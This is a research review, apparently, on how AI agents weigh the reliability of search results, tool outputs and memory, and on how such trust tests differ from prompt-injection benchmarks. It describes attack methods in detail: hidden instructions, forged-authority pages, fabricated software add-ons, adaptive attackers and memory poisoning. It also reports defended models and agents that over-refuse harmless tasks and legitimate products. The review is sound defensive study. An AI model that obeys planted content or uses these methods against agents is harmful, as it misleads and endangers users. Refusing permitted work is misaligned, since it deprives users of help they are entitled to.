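A label is the simplest way to tell an agent how far to trust a source. Yang and colleagues attached a reliability label to each false search result and instructed six models to take it into account. The models adopted the false answer in 70.3% of cases with a low-reliability label, 74.9% with a high-reliability label and 75.4% with no label. All six models adopted it less often with the low label than with the high one, but the difference was small. Numerical labels had an even smaller effect, with 71.5% adoption at a reliability of 0.10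 and 73.7% at 0.95. On a two-option question, raising the reliability from 0.10 to 0.95 should multiply the odds on the source's answer by 171. The labels had no clear effect when the models were not instructed to consider them.

Some of these models can respond much more strongly to a source's stated reliability. In the search test, Gemma 4 31B's adoption rate rose by only about one point between the 0.10 and 0.95 labels. But in Ravikiran and Vohra's multiple-choice test, the same model abandoned correct answers far more often when the source's stated accuracy was higher. One likely reason is that each multiple-choice question contained a single claim with its accuracy stated in the same sentence. In the search test, all the results for a question carried the same label, so the label could not help the model choose between them. The response also varies by model. The Qwen model in Ravikiran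 and Vohra's experiment switched answers in 26% to 28% of cases, whatever the stated accuracy.

A label may also reduce the use of correct information. Bronder added ten fields to the tool result, one of which marked the record as unchecked. Opus 5 adopted about as many false codes as before (15 of 24, compared with 14), but when the record was correct, it gave the code in only 3 of 12 trials, down from 11. The numbers are small, and any of the ten fields could have caused the drop. The search labels appeared only on false results, so that test could not have shown whether they reduced the use of correct ones.

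Instructions worked somewhat better. Yang and colleagues tested one that told models to compare a result with what they already knew, and another that told them to make a different kind of check if the result conflicted with their knowledge. The table gives averages for six models. Rows for correct returns show accuracy, and rows for false returns show the adoption rate.

| Source and return | No instruction | Compare | Verify |
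|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, correct | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% |
| Web search, false | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% |
| Sub-agent, correct | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% |
| Sub-agent, false | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% |
| Code executor, correct | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Code executor, false | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% |

In the sub-agent test, the instructions to verify and to compare improved discrimination between true and false claims about equally. If we count each claim that reaches the final summary as accepted, *d′* was about 0.90 with either instruction and 0.75 with neither. The instruction to compare kept out more false claims, but it also made the models more cautious, so they left out some true claims too. The effects differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. With the code executor, the instruction to verify lowered GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate by 29 points and GPT-5.4-mini's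 by 7, while the instruction to compare lowered them by 7 and 25 points respectively.

Training on a few hundred examples did little to stop models from adopting false answers. The best method showed three models pairs of responses to the same false result and rewarded the response that resisted it, which reduced adoption by one to five points. Training GPT-OSS-20B on examples of successful searches raised its adoption of false answers by 12 points and lowered its accuracy with correct results by 11. Larger training sets might do more, as might better-matched ones, since these examples came from a Qwen model.

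Steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to a model's internal activations as it writes, was promising in only one of three models. Yang and colleagues first found that a simple classifier could use the activations to tell, almost perfectly, whether a result the model went on to accept was correct or false. A mild adjustment based on the difference between these two cases reduced Qwen3-30B's adoption of false calculations from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy on those problems from 23% to 29%, without reducing its accuracy when the results were correct. In Gemma 4 31B, an adjustment of the same strength barely changed adoption and lowered accuracy from 17% to 7%. A strong adjustment nearly stopped Qwen from adopting false results, but it also reduced accuracy with correct ones from 100% to 10%.

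Shapira and colleagues found the same trade-off using a different method. In two small models, they switched off 1,000 weights that supported agreement with users' mistaken beliefs. The models then followed users' false claims less often but also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tools, even when those sources were right.

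## How trust tests differ from prompt-injection tests

A web page can mislead an agent with a false claim or with an instruction that the user never gave. The tests described so far use false claims, while prompt-injection tests use such instructions. Developers report prompt-injection results when they release new models. A good result on one kind of test is weak evidence that an agent will do well on the other.

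### What an injection test measures

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, has the usual design of a prompt-injection test. An honest user gives an agent a task that requires tools, and the tester hides an attacker's instruction in something the agent will read. In the loan example, the user would ask for the monthly payment, and the web page would include a line telling the agent to email the user's details to a stranger. AgentDojo combines 97 user tasks with attacker's tasks to make 949 cases. The attack succeeds if the agent makes the tool call the attacker wanted. A separate score records how often the agent completes the user's tasks, because an agent that did nothing would never obey an attacker.

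Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, a method for training models to resist injection, give a precise definition of the ideal response. Let *x* be everything the agent reads in a clean case, *x*′ the same text with an injection added, and *y* any response. A perfectly secure model satisfies

P(*y* | *x*′) = P(*y* | *x*)

The injection should therefore have no effect, whereas a claim should usually have some effect, and a larger one if its source is more reliable.

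The two kinds of test differ in four other ways, which the table sets beside this one.

| | Prompt-injection test | Trust test |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester plants | An instruction | A claim |
| Who is behind it | An attacker | Usually an honest source that makes mistakes |
| How the agent knows what to trust | Labels mark which text may give instructions | The agent has to judge from cues |
| Right response | Never obey | Rely more on more reliable sources |
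| Usual score | Worst case over many attempts | Average over typical cases |

The most important difference is whether untrusted text is labelled for the agent. Chen, Peng and colleagues exclude from the injection problem cases where the agent has to work out for itself which text to trust. They put all untrusted text in a separate message type and train the model to ignore instructions there. Such a label could not help in the loan example, because all three figures could have the same label.

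Worst-case scoring accounts for attackers who try repeatedly. Chen, Peng and colleagues let an automated attacker make up to 800 attempts on each of 80 AgentDojo cases, and counted a case as a failure if any attempt succeeded. Without special training, Qwen3.6-27B failed in 81.3% of cases. After their training, it obeyed none of AgentDojo's standard attacks but still failed in 8.8% of cases under the automated attacker. VentureBeat reports that repetition also helped attackers against Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, when it operated a computer screen without extra safeguards. The success rate rose from 17.8% for one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the rate would have reached 86% after ten, so the model must have resisted some attacks much more consistently than others.

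Developers report low prompt-injection success rates for newer models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), instructions hidden in content that agents processed succeeded in 2.94% to 3.77% of attempts on the three GPT-5.6 models. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. These are averages over attempts, so an attacker who could keep trying would have a higher chance of success. One type of attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against Sol. Resistance also improved in Claude Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September.

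### Ignoring instructions and believing false evidence

Chen, Ren and colleagues tested both kinds of manipulation in one framework, SearchGEO. They asked 13 models to recommend products or services in response to 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The agents searched stored copies of real Google results. Each model answered every question under seven conditions, for a total of 308 cases per model. In six conditions, the researchers had altered one to three of the ten results to promote a particular brand, and in the seventh they left the results unchanged. The table shows how often the agents recommended the brand, averaged over the models.

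| What the researchers planted | Success rate |
|---|---|
| An instruction hidden from human readers | 0.3% |
| A false claim hidden in the same places | 2.4% |
| A false search summary for a neutral page | 1.2% |
| One page with forged authority | 14.2% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% |
| A page with forged authority and two pages that cite it | 37.2% |

The 13 models would have scored almost the same on an injection test alone. Eleven never followed a hidden instruction, and the other two each did so in one of 44 cases. But when the false evidence had forged authority and linked citations, those eleven recommended the brand in 0% to 61% of cases, depending on the model.

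The gap between 0.3% and 37.2% has several causes, because the linked evidence was also visible and filled three results instead of one. The fairest comparison is between instructions and claims hidden in the same places, where claims succeeded in 14 of 572 cases and instructions in 2. Eight of the 14 came from one model, Gemini 3 Flash. Changing an instruction into a claim therefore helped the attacker somewhat, but making the claim visible and well supported helped far more.

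Some of that support worked because the model responded sensibly to what it saw. When Chen, Ren and colleagues varied the number of apparently independent pages, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the brand in 39% of cases with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single page made little difference, as it should. The pages' position in the results did not clearly matter either, which counts against Shah and Ozgur's suggestion that agents treat a high ranking as a sign of quality. Most models followed the linked pages more often than the three apparently independent ones, which is harder to justify because two of the linked pages cited the forged authority and so added little evidence of their own.

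An attack's success rate can also be low because the agent takes little notice of its search results, and such an agent gains little from true results too. GPT-5.4-mini recommended the brand in only 0.8% of SearchGEO's attack cases, although it had repeated 72% of the false search answers in Yang and colleagues' test. Every search result in that test supported the false answer, while SearchGEO left at least seven genuine results in place. GPT-5.4-mini also made only 1.4 searches per case in SearchGEO, and Chen, Ren and colleagues suggest that the GPT models relied mainly on what they already knew.

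Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended a planted brand. It often identified the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the other pages. But an agent that rejected every unfamiliar brand would get the same score, because the main test contained no unfamiliar brands that deserved a recommendation.

In a smaller experiment, Chen, Ren and colleagues asked models about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real program for running agents, in ten situations such as payroll and trading. With clean search results, Sonnet wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in 8 of the 10 and gave a useful answer in none, while GPT-5.4-mini gave a useful answer in all 10. The researchers then planted three pages recommending an add-on that did not exist. Sonnet rejected it every time, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted it every time and supplied the command to install it. In a wider set of 18 cases covering three products,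 GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 of the fabricated add-ons, GPT-5.5 accepted 16 and Sonnet accepted none.

In the ten OpenClaw situations, Sonnet was unhelpful whether or not the add-on was real, and the other model was helpful either way. The two differed greatly in response bias, but neither showed much discrimination between real and fake add-ons. An attack test would have ranked Sonnet far ahead, while a test with only clean results would have ranked it last.

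Sonnet's distrust seems to have been fairly specific. It rejected none of 11 legitimate products in clean cases about other software. When the researchers changed four of the OpenClaw tasks so that the agent would only read data, Sonnet stopped rejecting the product, though it still gave no useful answer in three of the four. These samples are too small to estimate how often the model rejects legitimate products in general.

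### False content as an attack

An agent trained against prompt injection can still act on the information it reads, as it must to do its tasks. In one task described by Chen, Peng and colleagues, a user asks the agent to replace some running shoes if their rating is below 4.0. The agent finds that they are rated 3.2 and buys another pair, rated 4.4, for $80.49. If the seller had faked the 4.4 rating, they would have made the sale without giving the agent any instructions.

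*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) argues that security researchers should treat a lie told to an agent as an attack, even if it contains no instructions. An agent is meant to change its decisions in response to the information it finds, so anyone who supplies that information has some control over them. A false promise of a refund can therefore redirect a purchase as effectively as an instruction to ignore competitors. A defence that looks for instructions will miss the promise, because a false promise can be worded exactly like a true one.

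Schlichtkrull proposes automated fact-checking as the remedy. The agent would pick out the claims that matter most, look for independent evidence, assess the source, decide what to believe and explain that decision to the user. A trust test rewards much the same steps, but Schlichtkrull's proposal also assumes that somebody may be lying.

To see how far current models were from this, Schlichtkrull gave 19 of them 60 false or misleading documents about subjects such as investments, medicine and charities. The models had to decide whether to include each document in a summary for the user. Inclusion rates ranged from 61.7% (Claude Sonnet 4) to 98.3%. The models included documents about fake charities most often, at an average rate of 99.5%.

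Adding a sentence that refuted the document lowered GPT-4.1's rate from 90% to 45%, a critical description of the source lowered it to 25%, and the two together lowered it to 6.7%. Sonnet 4's rate fell to zero with both. This shows that models can use good criticism when they are given it. The result is weaker evidence for fact-checking as a defence, because the agents did not have to find the criticism, and the criticism was always correct. Schlichtkrull notes that the best fact-checking systems judged only 60% to 65% of real claims correctly. The experiment also included no honest documents, so a model that left everything out would have had a perfect score.

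### Labels that do not track truth

Developers could try to avoid fact-checking by marking where each piece of information came from. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this idea on Aegis, a memory system made by the author's own company. Aegis stores what an agent has read or heard and retrieves the most relevant items for each new question. Before storing an item, it screens it and labels it by source channel, such as "internal" for the user's own conversations and "untrusted" for web pages.

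Karunanidhi added 360 false statements to the memory, three for each of 120 questions. They contained no instructions and made up only 1.2% of the stored items, but the agent's accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. The screening system caught 83% of the indirect injections in a separate test, but it stopped none of the false statements. That is unsurprising, because a false statement about how many playlists a user has looks just like a true one.

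That left the labels. Aegis ranks stored items by a weighted sum, which in simplified form is

score = *w*ₛ × similarity to the question + *w*ₜ × trust in the channel

where trust is 0.7 for internal items and 0 for untrusted ones. An untrusted item outranks an internal one if its advantage in similarity exceeds 0.7*w*ₜ/*w*ₛ. With the standard weights, that threshold was 0.175. The false statements used the wording of the questions and had an advantage of 0.32, so the labels made almost no difference. Raising the threshold to 0.544 increased accuracy from 30% to 47.5%.

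This experiment could not reveal a serious flaw in the higher weight, because only false statements carried the untrusted label and so the label alone showed which statements were false. Karunanidhi therefore built another version of the memory in which nothing was false and the true evidence came through an untrusted channel. Accuracy was 85.8% when the system ignored the labels and 4.2% with the higher weight, because the system no longer retrieved any of the evidence.

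This extreme case comes from one system, but the arithmetic applies to any system that ranks items in this way. The result is also unfavorable to the author's own product. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of retrieved items that can come from untrusted channels, though nobody has tested this. The case shows that a trust test needs some true items labeled untrusted and some false items labeled trusted. Otherwise, an agent can score well by following the labels, just as a model could pass the SMeL Test by ranking web addresses.

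### Why no fixed rule blocks only attacks

Suppose an email asks an agent to pay a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) uses a case like this to argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack without also blocking some legitimate requests.

The formal version compares two situations, one in which the approval is real and one in which an attacker has invented it. If the agent can't verify the approval, it sees the same thing in both, so it must pay the refund with the same probability *p*. It therefore helps the attacker with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate refund with probability 1 − *p*. These probabilities add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other, and better reasoning can't change that.

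The conclusion depends on what the agent can check. If it can look up the approval in a company record that the attacker can't alter, the two situations no longer look alike. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof doesn't show that such indistinguishable pairs exist in every deployment, but they expect them to become more common as agents take on more work without supervision. The argument therefore supports building ways to check claims rather than giving up on defences.

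Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested existing defences with pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one email of each pair, the clause claimed that the assistant already had authority to act. Two versions of a filter for detecting injections scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart, where 0.5 is chance. The filters were given only the email, but the assistant's actual authority depended on what the user had said.

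Training against injection did not help either. When the user asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54% of the emails that claimed authority, and a version trained to resist injection replied to 88%. In another test, with more obvious attacks, neither version obeyed, but learning to ignore such messages seems to have made the trained version less likely to warn the user about them. It reported 54.6% of the suspicious emails, compared with 89.8% for the original.

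### Defences that reject harmless text

Some defences block content that is clearly legitimate. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models two harmless exam questions in one prompt. Llama 3 refused the second question 4% of the time before training with a defence called StruQ, and 90% of the time after. The trained model refused the first question only 6% of the time. In the attacks used for training, the injected instruction often comes after the real task, so the model appears to have learned to refuse whatever comes later.

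Single words can have a similar effect on filters that screen text before a model reads it. One commercial filter, Lakera Guard, rejected 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts but 58.5% of harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. Those words explain only part of the difference, since the filter still rejected 47.7% of the same prompts after Li and colleagues removed the words. Removing them lowered the rejection rate of ProtectAI's filter from 53.9% to 23.8%. Li and colleagues also argue that defended models do worse on unfamiliar topics, but this is less certain because they did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones.

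Training need not cause over-rejection. The defended Qwen3.6-27B did about as well as the original on nine benchmarks of ordinary tasks. But the problem persists in commercial models. Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of the harmless tasks in AgentDyn, a set of 60 in which the agent has to change its plans according to what it reads, while GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. Chen, Peng and colleagues attribute much of Opus 5's shortfall to excessive refusals, which would have looked like good security if the test had not included harmless tasks.

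### Why security needs more than calibration

A security engineer could still object to using a trust test as evidence of safety, because calibration measures average performance and an attacker looks for exceptions. In the refund example, suppose that paying a forged claim costs $500 and delaying a real one costs $20. If the agent can't check, it should pay as long as fewer than 3.8% of such emails are forgeries. Errors on an honest web page don't become more common because an agent believes them, but once attackers learn that the agent pays, they will send more forgeries, and a policy that was right last month will become expensive.

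Attackers can also search for wording that works. If each version of a false claim had an independent 1% chance of convincing the agent, 800 versions would almost certainly include one that worked. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found a similar effect with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that never recommended a planted brand in SearchGEO. Their original emails got the model to send an unauthorised reply in 0.67% of cases. When an automated attacker could revise the emails, with up to 45 attempts per case, it succeeded in 96.7% of 150 cases. The tasks were different, but a perfect score against fixed false claims clearly does not guarantee much against an attacker who adapts.

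OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that detecting a well-developed attack is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, so developers should limit the damage a deceived agent can do. A company does this with human staff when it caps the refunds one employee can approve. ChatGPT similarly blocks certain transfers of information to third parties, or shows the user what it would send and asks for confirmation.

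This is a strong argument for limits on actions. A cap on refunds holds however convincing the email is, and good judgment alone can't guarantee that. But such limits do little for a user who only wants information. An agent that reports $433.33 as the loan payment has taken no dangerous action, but the user may still choose the wrong loan. Permission settings could prevent that only by stopping the agent from reporting anything it has read. Developers therefore need to set worst-case limits on what agents do and also calibrate what agents believe and tell people.

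### Running both tests on one agent

The two tests can use the same tasks, tools and instructions. In the loan example, the tester would prepare four versions of a web page, with a correct or incorrect payment and with or without a foreign instruction. The tester would show the agent each version twice, once from a reliable source and once from an unreliable one, starting a new conversation each time. The tester would record whether the agent obeyed the instruction, which payment it reported, whether it checked the payment and whether it warned the user.

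The trust scores should come only from the pages without a foreign instruction. An instruction to email the user's details to a stranger is good evidence that something is wrong with the page, so a calibrated agent may also trust the payment figure less. Testers can measure this drop in trust on the pages that combine a correct figure with a foreign instruction. Some clean pages should also contain harmless instructions meant for human readers, such as "enter the loan amount before reading the table". An agent that rejects those pages is reacting to text merely because it is phrased as an instruction.

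The injection test needs an attacker that adapts and has a set number of attempts per task, because a handful of fixed attacks is not enough. Even 0 successes in 44 cases, the result for most models in SearchGEO, is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6.6%. The tester should report the share of tasks on which any attempt succeeded, separately from the trust scores. If the two were combined, an agent that believes every false page could make up for it by resisting injected instructions.

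| | Relies more on better sources | Does not distinguish between sources |
|---|---|---|
| **Resists foreign instructions** | Good on both, within the range of sources and attacks tested | Look at the clean pages to see whether the agent believes everything or rejects everything |
| **Obeys foreign instructions** | Judges information well but lets its sources direct it | Check that the agent can do the task on clean pages before blaming its trust |

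An agent that resists instructions but cannot distinguish between sources is the easiest to misjudge, because its injection score looks reassuring. In SearchGEO's add-on experiment, both the model that accepted nearly everything and the one that rejected everything fit this description. The first needs better ways to check claims, and the second needs practice with legitimate but unfamiliar content. Stronger injection training could make the second model worse.

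If an agent judges sources well but obeys instructions it finds in outside content, training such as SecPO may help. Until it does, the developer should restrict what the agent can do after reading such content. Teaching the agent to doubt web pages in general would be a poor remedy, because the agent would lose its good judgment about sources.

If an agent fails both tests but can do the task on clean pages, the developer should restrict its actions first, because those limits work whatever the agent believes. Even with those limits, the agent should not summarise outside sources for users unless someone checks its answers.

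## Judging whether a score shows a disposition

Suppose an agent copies the loan payment of $433.33 from the unsigned web page in 80 of 100 runs. Its developer wants to know what it will do with a medical page or a supplier's report, cases nobody has tested. The score helps predict those cases only if it reflects a disposition, a tendency of the model that persists across tasks, wordings and occasions.

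A disposition concerns what a model would do under a range of conditions, so any one condition can hide it. For example, a credulous agent may pass a test if its instructions tell it to verify every figure. The tester therefore has to state the conditions along with the tendency. "The model is gullible" is too vague to test, but a tester can check whether the model relies on anonymous pages more than the evidence warrants when it can recognise them as anonymous, is free to check them, and has no instructions about sources.

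### Other explanations for the same score

Several other things could have produced the 80 copied figures. Each suggests a different change to the test.

| Possible cause | What the tester changes | Result that supports this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot recognise a bad source or claim | Ask it to judge the source and the claim on their own | It judges them no better than chance |
| The agent lacked information about the source | State each source's reliability in the developer's instructions | It copies less from the poor source but not from the good one |
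| The agent was obeying the test prompt | Remove or reword the instruction to use the source | It copies less |
| The agent suspected a test | Put the same choice inside an ordinary task | Its behaviour changes |
| The model has a disposition to over-trust such pages | Make all these changes, and vary the topic, channel and date | It still copies more than the evidence warrants |

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) shows why the tester should measure ability separately. It gave seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, false statements adapted from exam questions in five languages. One prompt asked whether the statement was true. In the others, a student asked for search terms related to the statement, or a professor asked for papers about it. Models generally objected less often to the student and the professor than when asked directly whether the same statement was true, so ignorance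 can't explain all the missing objections. Of the answers to the student and the professor, 65.3% contained an objection, and 29.4% mixed an objection with praise or agreement.

The models may have said nothing because they trusted the statement too readily, or because the student asked only for search terms. Adding "tell me about any mistakes you notice" to the prompt would help to distinguish these explanations. The models also objected less when the prompt attributed the statement to a textbook than when it attributed it to a friend. Deferring to the textbook is sensible when a model is unsure of the facts, but harder to defend when the model can identify the same statement as false.

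### Varying the test

To show a disposition, the gap between an agent's reliance and the warranted amount must persist in the same direction when the tester varies the conditions. The agent's behaviour may still change, because the warranted response changes too. In the earlier example, a $2 check on the 95% tool wasn't worth buying when an error cost $10, but it would be if an error cost $100. An agent that checks in 20% of runs at both stakes checks too often when an error costs $10 and far too rarely when it costs $100. Testing only the $100 case would suggest a disposition to over-trust, while testing both shows that the agent checks at a fixed rate regardless of the stakes.

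The tester should also vary the wording and the channel, and work out the warranted response each time. They should repeat part of the test on a later date, because Bronder saw a model adopt a false code half as often after four days.

A tester can investigate why an agent misjudges sources by telling it how reliable each one is. If the agent then treats them correctly, it can use reliability information but had not inferred it from the cues. If nothing changes, the tester still has to find out whether the agent understood the information, for example by asking it which source is better. The SMeL Test found models that could rank sources correctly but used the worse ones anyway, so testers need to measure both ranking and behaviour.

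The last step is to test the agent on natural tasks, with real pages and errors that nobody planted. A tendency that appears only when two short passages are shown side by side may be a habit of answering that kind of question rather than a general disposition. Chen's criteria for counting reduced checking as trust, such as whether it depends on the partner's history, serve a similar purpose in repeated games.

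### Identical content under different names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) carried out several of these steps with 12 models. Ten have between 1.2 and 14.7 billion parameters, and the other two, GPT-4.1 mini and nano, have no published size. All are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The sources were news outlets, places where researchers publish, and shopping sites.

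Khan and colleagues measured preferences in two ways. In the direct version, they named two sources and asked the model which was better, for example which had higher journalistic standards. In the indirect version, they showed the model two items with the same meaning, each attributed to a different source, and asked it to choose one by the same standard. They had a language model write 25 such pairs of news stories for each set of outlets. They controlled for the order of the two items, so a model that ignored the names should have favoured no source overall.

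A source's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Ranking sources by this score gives each model a direct and an indirect ranking, which Khan and colleagues compared using Kendall's tau. To calculate it, take every possible pair of sources and count the pairs that the two rankings put in the same order (*C*) and in opposite orders (*D*). Without ties,

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

Tau runs from −1 to 1, like the rank correlations used to compare tools. If two rankings of four outlets differ only in the order of the top two, they agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

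Agreement between the direct and indirect rankings varied widely by model and type of source, so asking a model which outlets it prefers does not reliably predict which stories it will pick. The larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the sources similarly. Further training can change these preferences, as two models built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama base had very different ones.

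The preferences also depended on the subject. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health and medicine, but 19% when they were about computer vision. The electronics retailer Best Buy won 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. This is mostly good judgment, because a source's reliability depends on the kind of claim. But some results were odd. For papers on computational linguistics, a physics and mathematics journal called *Symmetry* ranked above a specialist machine-translation conference.

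To see what explained the preferences, Khan and colleagues replaced the names with credentials. Models consistently favoured publications with a higher h5-index, which is the largest number *h* such that *h* articles from the past five years have at least *h* citations each. They were much less consistent about other credentials. GPT-4.1 mini seemed to favour news sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but those with more followers when choosing stories. Models also responded differently to an outlet's age in years than to its founding date, although both give the same information.

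GPT-4.1 nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but in 53% under its handle on the social network X. A test that uses only one form of a name may therefore measure whether the model recognises the source rather than how much the model trusts it.

Khan and colleagues then used real articles about 3,855 news events, each covered by a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The models chose different articles when the outlets' names were shown, and their choices shifted again when the names were swapped between articles. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect, and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist ones. More specific instructions worked better in a separate test with Amazon sellers. When told to prioritise price, GPT-4.1 nano chose the cheapest seller in 70% of cases, up from 48.4%.

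A preference that persists when a model is told to drop it is more likely to be a disposition than one that disappears when the prompt changes. But it isn't necessarily a bias. If a model has to say which of two equally well-written stories has higher journalistic standards, the outlet's name is almost the only evidence it has. Khan and colleagues describe the preferences without judging whether they are desirable.

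### What a forced choice leaves out

A forced choice shows which source a model prefers, but not by how much. Suppose one model estimates that two outlets are right 95% and 94% of the time, and another estimates 95% and 40%. If each always picks the source it rates higher, both will choose the first outlet every time. The medical journal's 96% score means that the models chose it over nearly every rival, not that they would accept 96% of what it published.

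The order also doesn't show whether the agent trusts each outlet as much as it should. An agent could rank 60 outlets perfectly and still reject the best one, or believe the worst one whenever it appeared alone. When Khan and colleagues had the model choose between identical items, it couldn't answer "neither", open another page or pay for a check, so its choices don't show whether it would have done any of these.

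Testers can add those options and set a price for checking. They can also measure how strong a preference is by making the preferred source's item worse until the agent switches. If an agent accepts a hotel without the requested parking because a favourite website lists it, the preference leaves the user worse off. Choosing that website's hotel over an equally good one is usually harmless.

### Source preferences in working agents

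*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen3.5 27B. The test used 4,822 requests, for which the models searched the web for products, accommodation or scholarly papers. An agent received up to ten results per search and could select several. A separate model, which saw no web addresses or source names, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. It agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

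Song, Park and colleagues compared results from different sources that met the same requirements. They showed each list in every rotation, so that each result appeared once in every position. Because sources faced different rivals, they then gave each source a rating β, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rate competitors from paired results. For results from sources *i* and *j*, the relative chances of the possible outcomes are

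only *i* selected : only *j* selected : both or neither = e^βᵢ : e^βⱼ : νe^((βᵢ+βⱼ)/2)

where ν sets how common ties are. The average source has β = 0. A source's preference score is how much more often its results win than lose against that average source:

score = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + νe^(β/2))

With ν = 2, for example, a rating of 0.5 gives a score of 0.12, so the agent should select that source's results 12 percentage points more often than the average source's.

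Every model preferred some sources and avoided others in all three areas. Most models agreed on which sources to prefer or avoid. All 12 favoured Walmart, for instance, while ten favoured Booking.com and half avoided Expedia.

The harm to users appeared when one result met one fewer requirement than the other. When the agent selected exactly one of the two, it took the worse result 68% of the time if that result came from a preferred source and the better one from an avoided source, but 2% of the time if the sources were reversed. Both figures are medians across models and areas. They probably overstate the effect of the names, because Song, Park and colleagues used the same runs to decide which sources were preferred. A site with fuller descriptions could count as preferred even if agents ignored its name.

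Two controlled experiments isolated the effect of source names. Song, Park and colleagues hid the web addresses and names, then restored them. Restoring them raised the average score of preferred sources by 5.8 points and lowered that of avoided sources by 5.9. The median scores among the most common preferred and avoided sources were +15 and −18. The comparison is rough because it covers different sets of sources, but it suggests that much of the apparent preference came from something other than the name.

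In the other experiment, agents chose between two equally suitable results, and the researchers swapped the source labels without changing the text. In every model and area, agents chose a result more often when it had the preferred label. The increase was 19 to 65 points for products, 3 to 24 for accommodation and 9 to 21 for papers. This is the study's strongest evidence that the labels themselves affect which result agents choose.

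### Supplying the missing information

Some of these preferences may be reasonable guesses. When a user asked for a product below a certain price and the result didn't show a price, agents sometimes justified choosing a preferred shop by saying it was usually cheap. Song, Park and colleagues tested this explanation by giving both products the same price, within the user's limit.

Adding the price lowered the rate at which Tulu 3 8B chose the preferred shop from 87.6% to 59.3%, removing three quarters of its excess over an even split. Qwen3.5 27B's rate fell only from 96.4% to 93.6%. Missing price information therefore explains most of Tulu's preference but hardly any of Qwen's, although the two looked similar before the change. Qwen's choices could still reflect assumptions about other missing details, such as delivery or returns, so a tester would need to supply those before calling the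 remaining preference a disposition.

Telling the agents that a shop's web address was unrelated to price changed their choices by at most 1.3 points. Telling them that the shop they avoided was usually cheap reduced how often they chose the preferred one by 7 to 23 points. As in Khan and colleagues' experiments, an instruction to disregard something did little, while one that gave the agent something specific to act on had an effect.

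A source preference can also begin as a useful association. Song, Park and colleagues trained three models to choose the better of two products, using invented shop names. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the 5,000 training pairs, the models later chose that shop in 70% to 75% of cases where the products were equally good. When it had the better product in 20% of training pairs, they chose it in 25% to 29% of those cases. Balanced training left the rate near 50% and nearly eliminated an existing preference for Amazon. Such a preference can last after training and still be a narrow habit tied to one name.

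### Noticing why someone is speaking

Like a name, a speaker's motive is a cue to reliability. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models discount advice from people who gain by giving it. The study is useful here because it moves from simple scenarios to natural material.

In the simple scenarios, someone recommended a financial, property or medical option. The speaker ranged from a stranger to someone close to the listener, and could earn different amounts if the listener followed the advice. Wu and colleagues compared the models' responses with a rational standard in which the speaker weighs two rewards:

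joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

Here λ measures how much the speaker cares about the listener. A speaker with a low λ and a large commission would recommend the product whether or not it was good, so the recommendation is weak evidence. Wu and colleagues asked each model separately how trustworthy the speaker was, how attractive the payment was, and how good the product seemed after the recommendation. They then calculated whether the third answer followed from the other two.

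For the four large ordinary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average correlation with the rational standard was between 0.79 and 0.91. The reasoning models did worse. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when the speaker advised the model itself, but −0.14 when the model was helping a user who had received the advice. A tester who used only one of these roles would have reached opposite conclusions about the model depending on which role they chose.

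Wu and colleagues then used 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with brand and product names removed. The correlations for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B were all below 0.2. Adding a sentence that asked the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations to between 0.03 and 0.31. The models generally matched the standard better on shorter segments than on longer ones, which suggests that other details distracted them.

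The drop is good evidence that success in the simple scenarios doesn't automatically carry over, but it may exaggerate the loss of judgment. Payments in the scenarios ranged from nothing to $1,000, whereas sponsors had paid for every segment in the natural test. If motives varied less across the segments, they would explain less of the variation in ratings, even for a careful listener. The segments also described the products, which the rational standard ignored. A tester could address both problems by pairing each advert with an unpaid recommendation in the same words.

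### When the agent suspects a test

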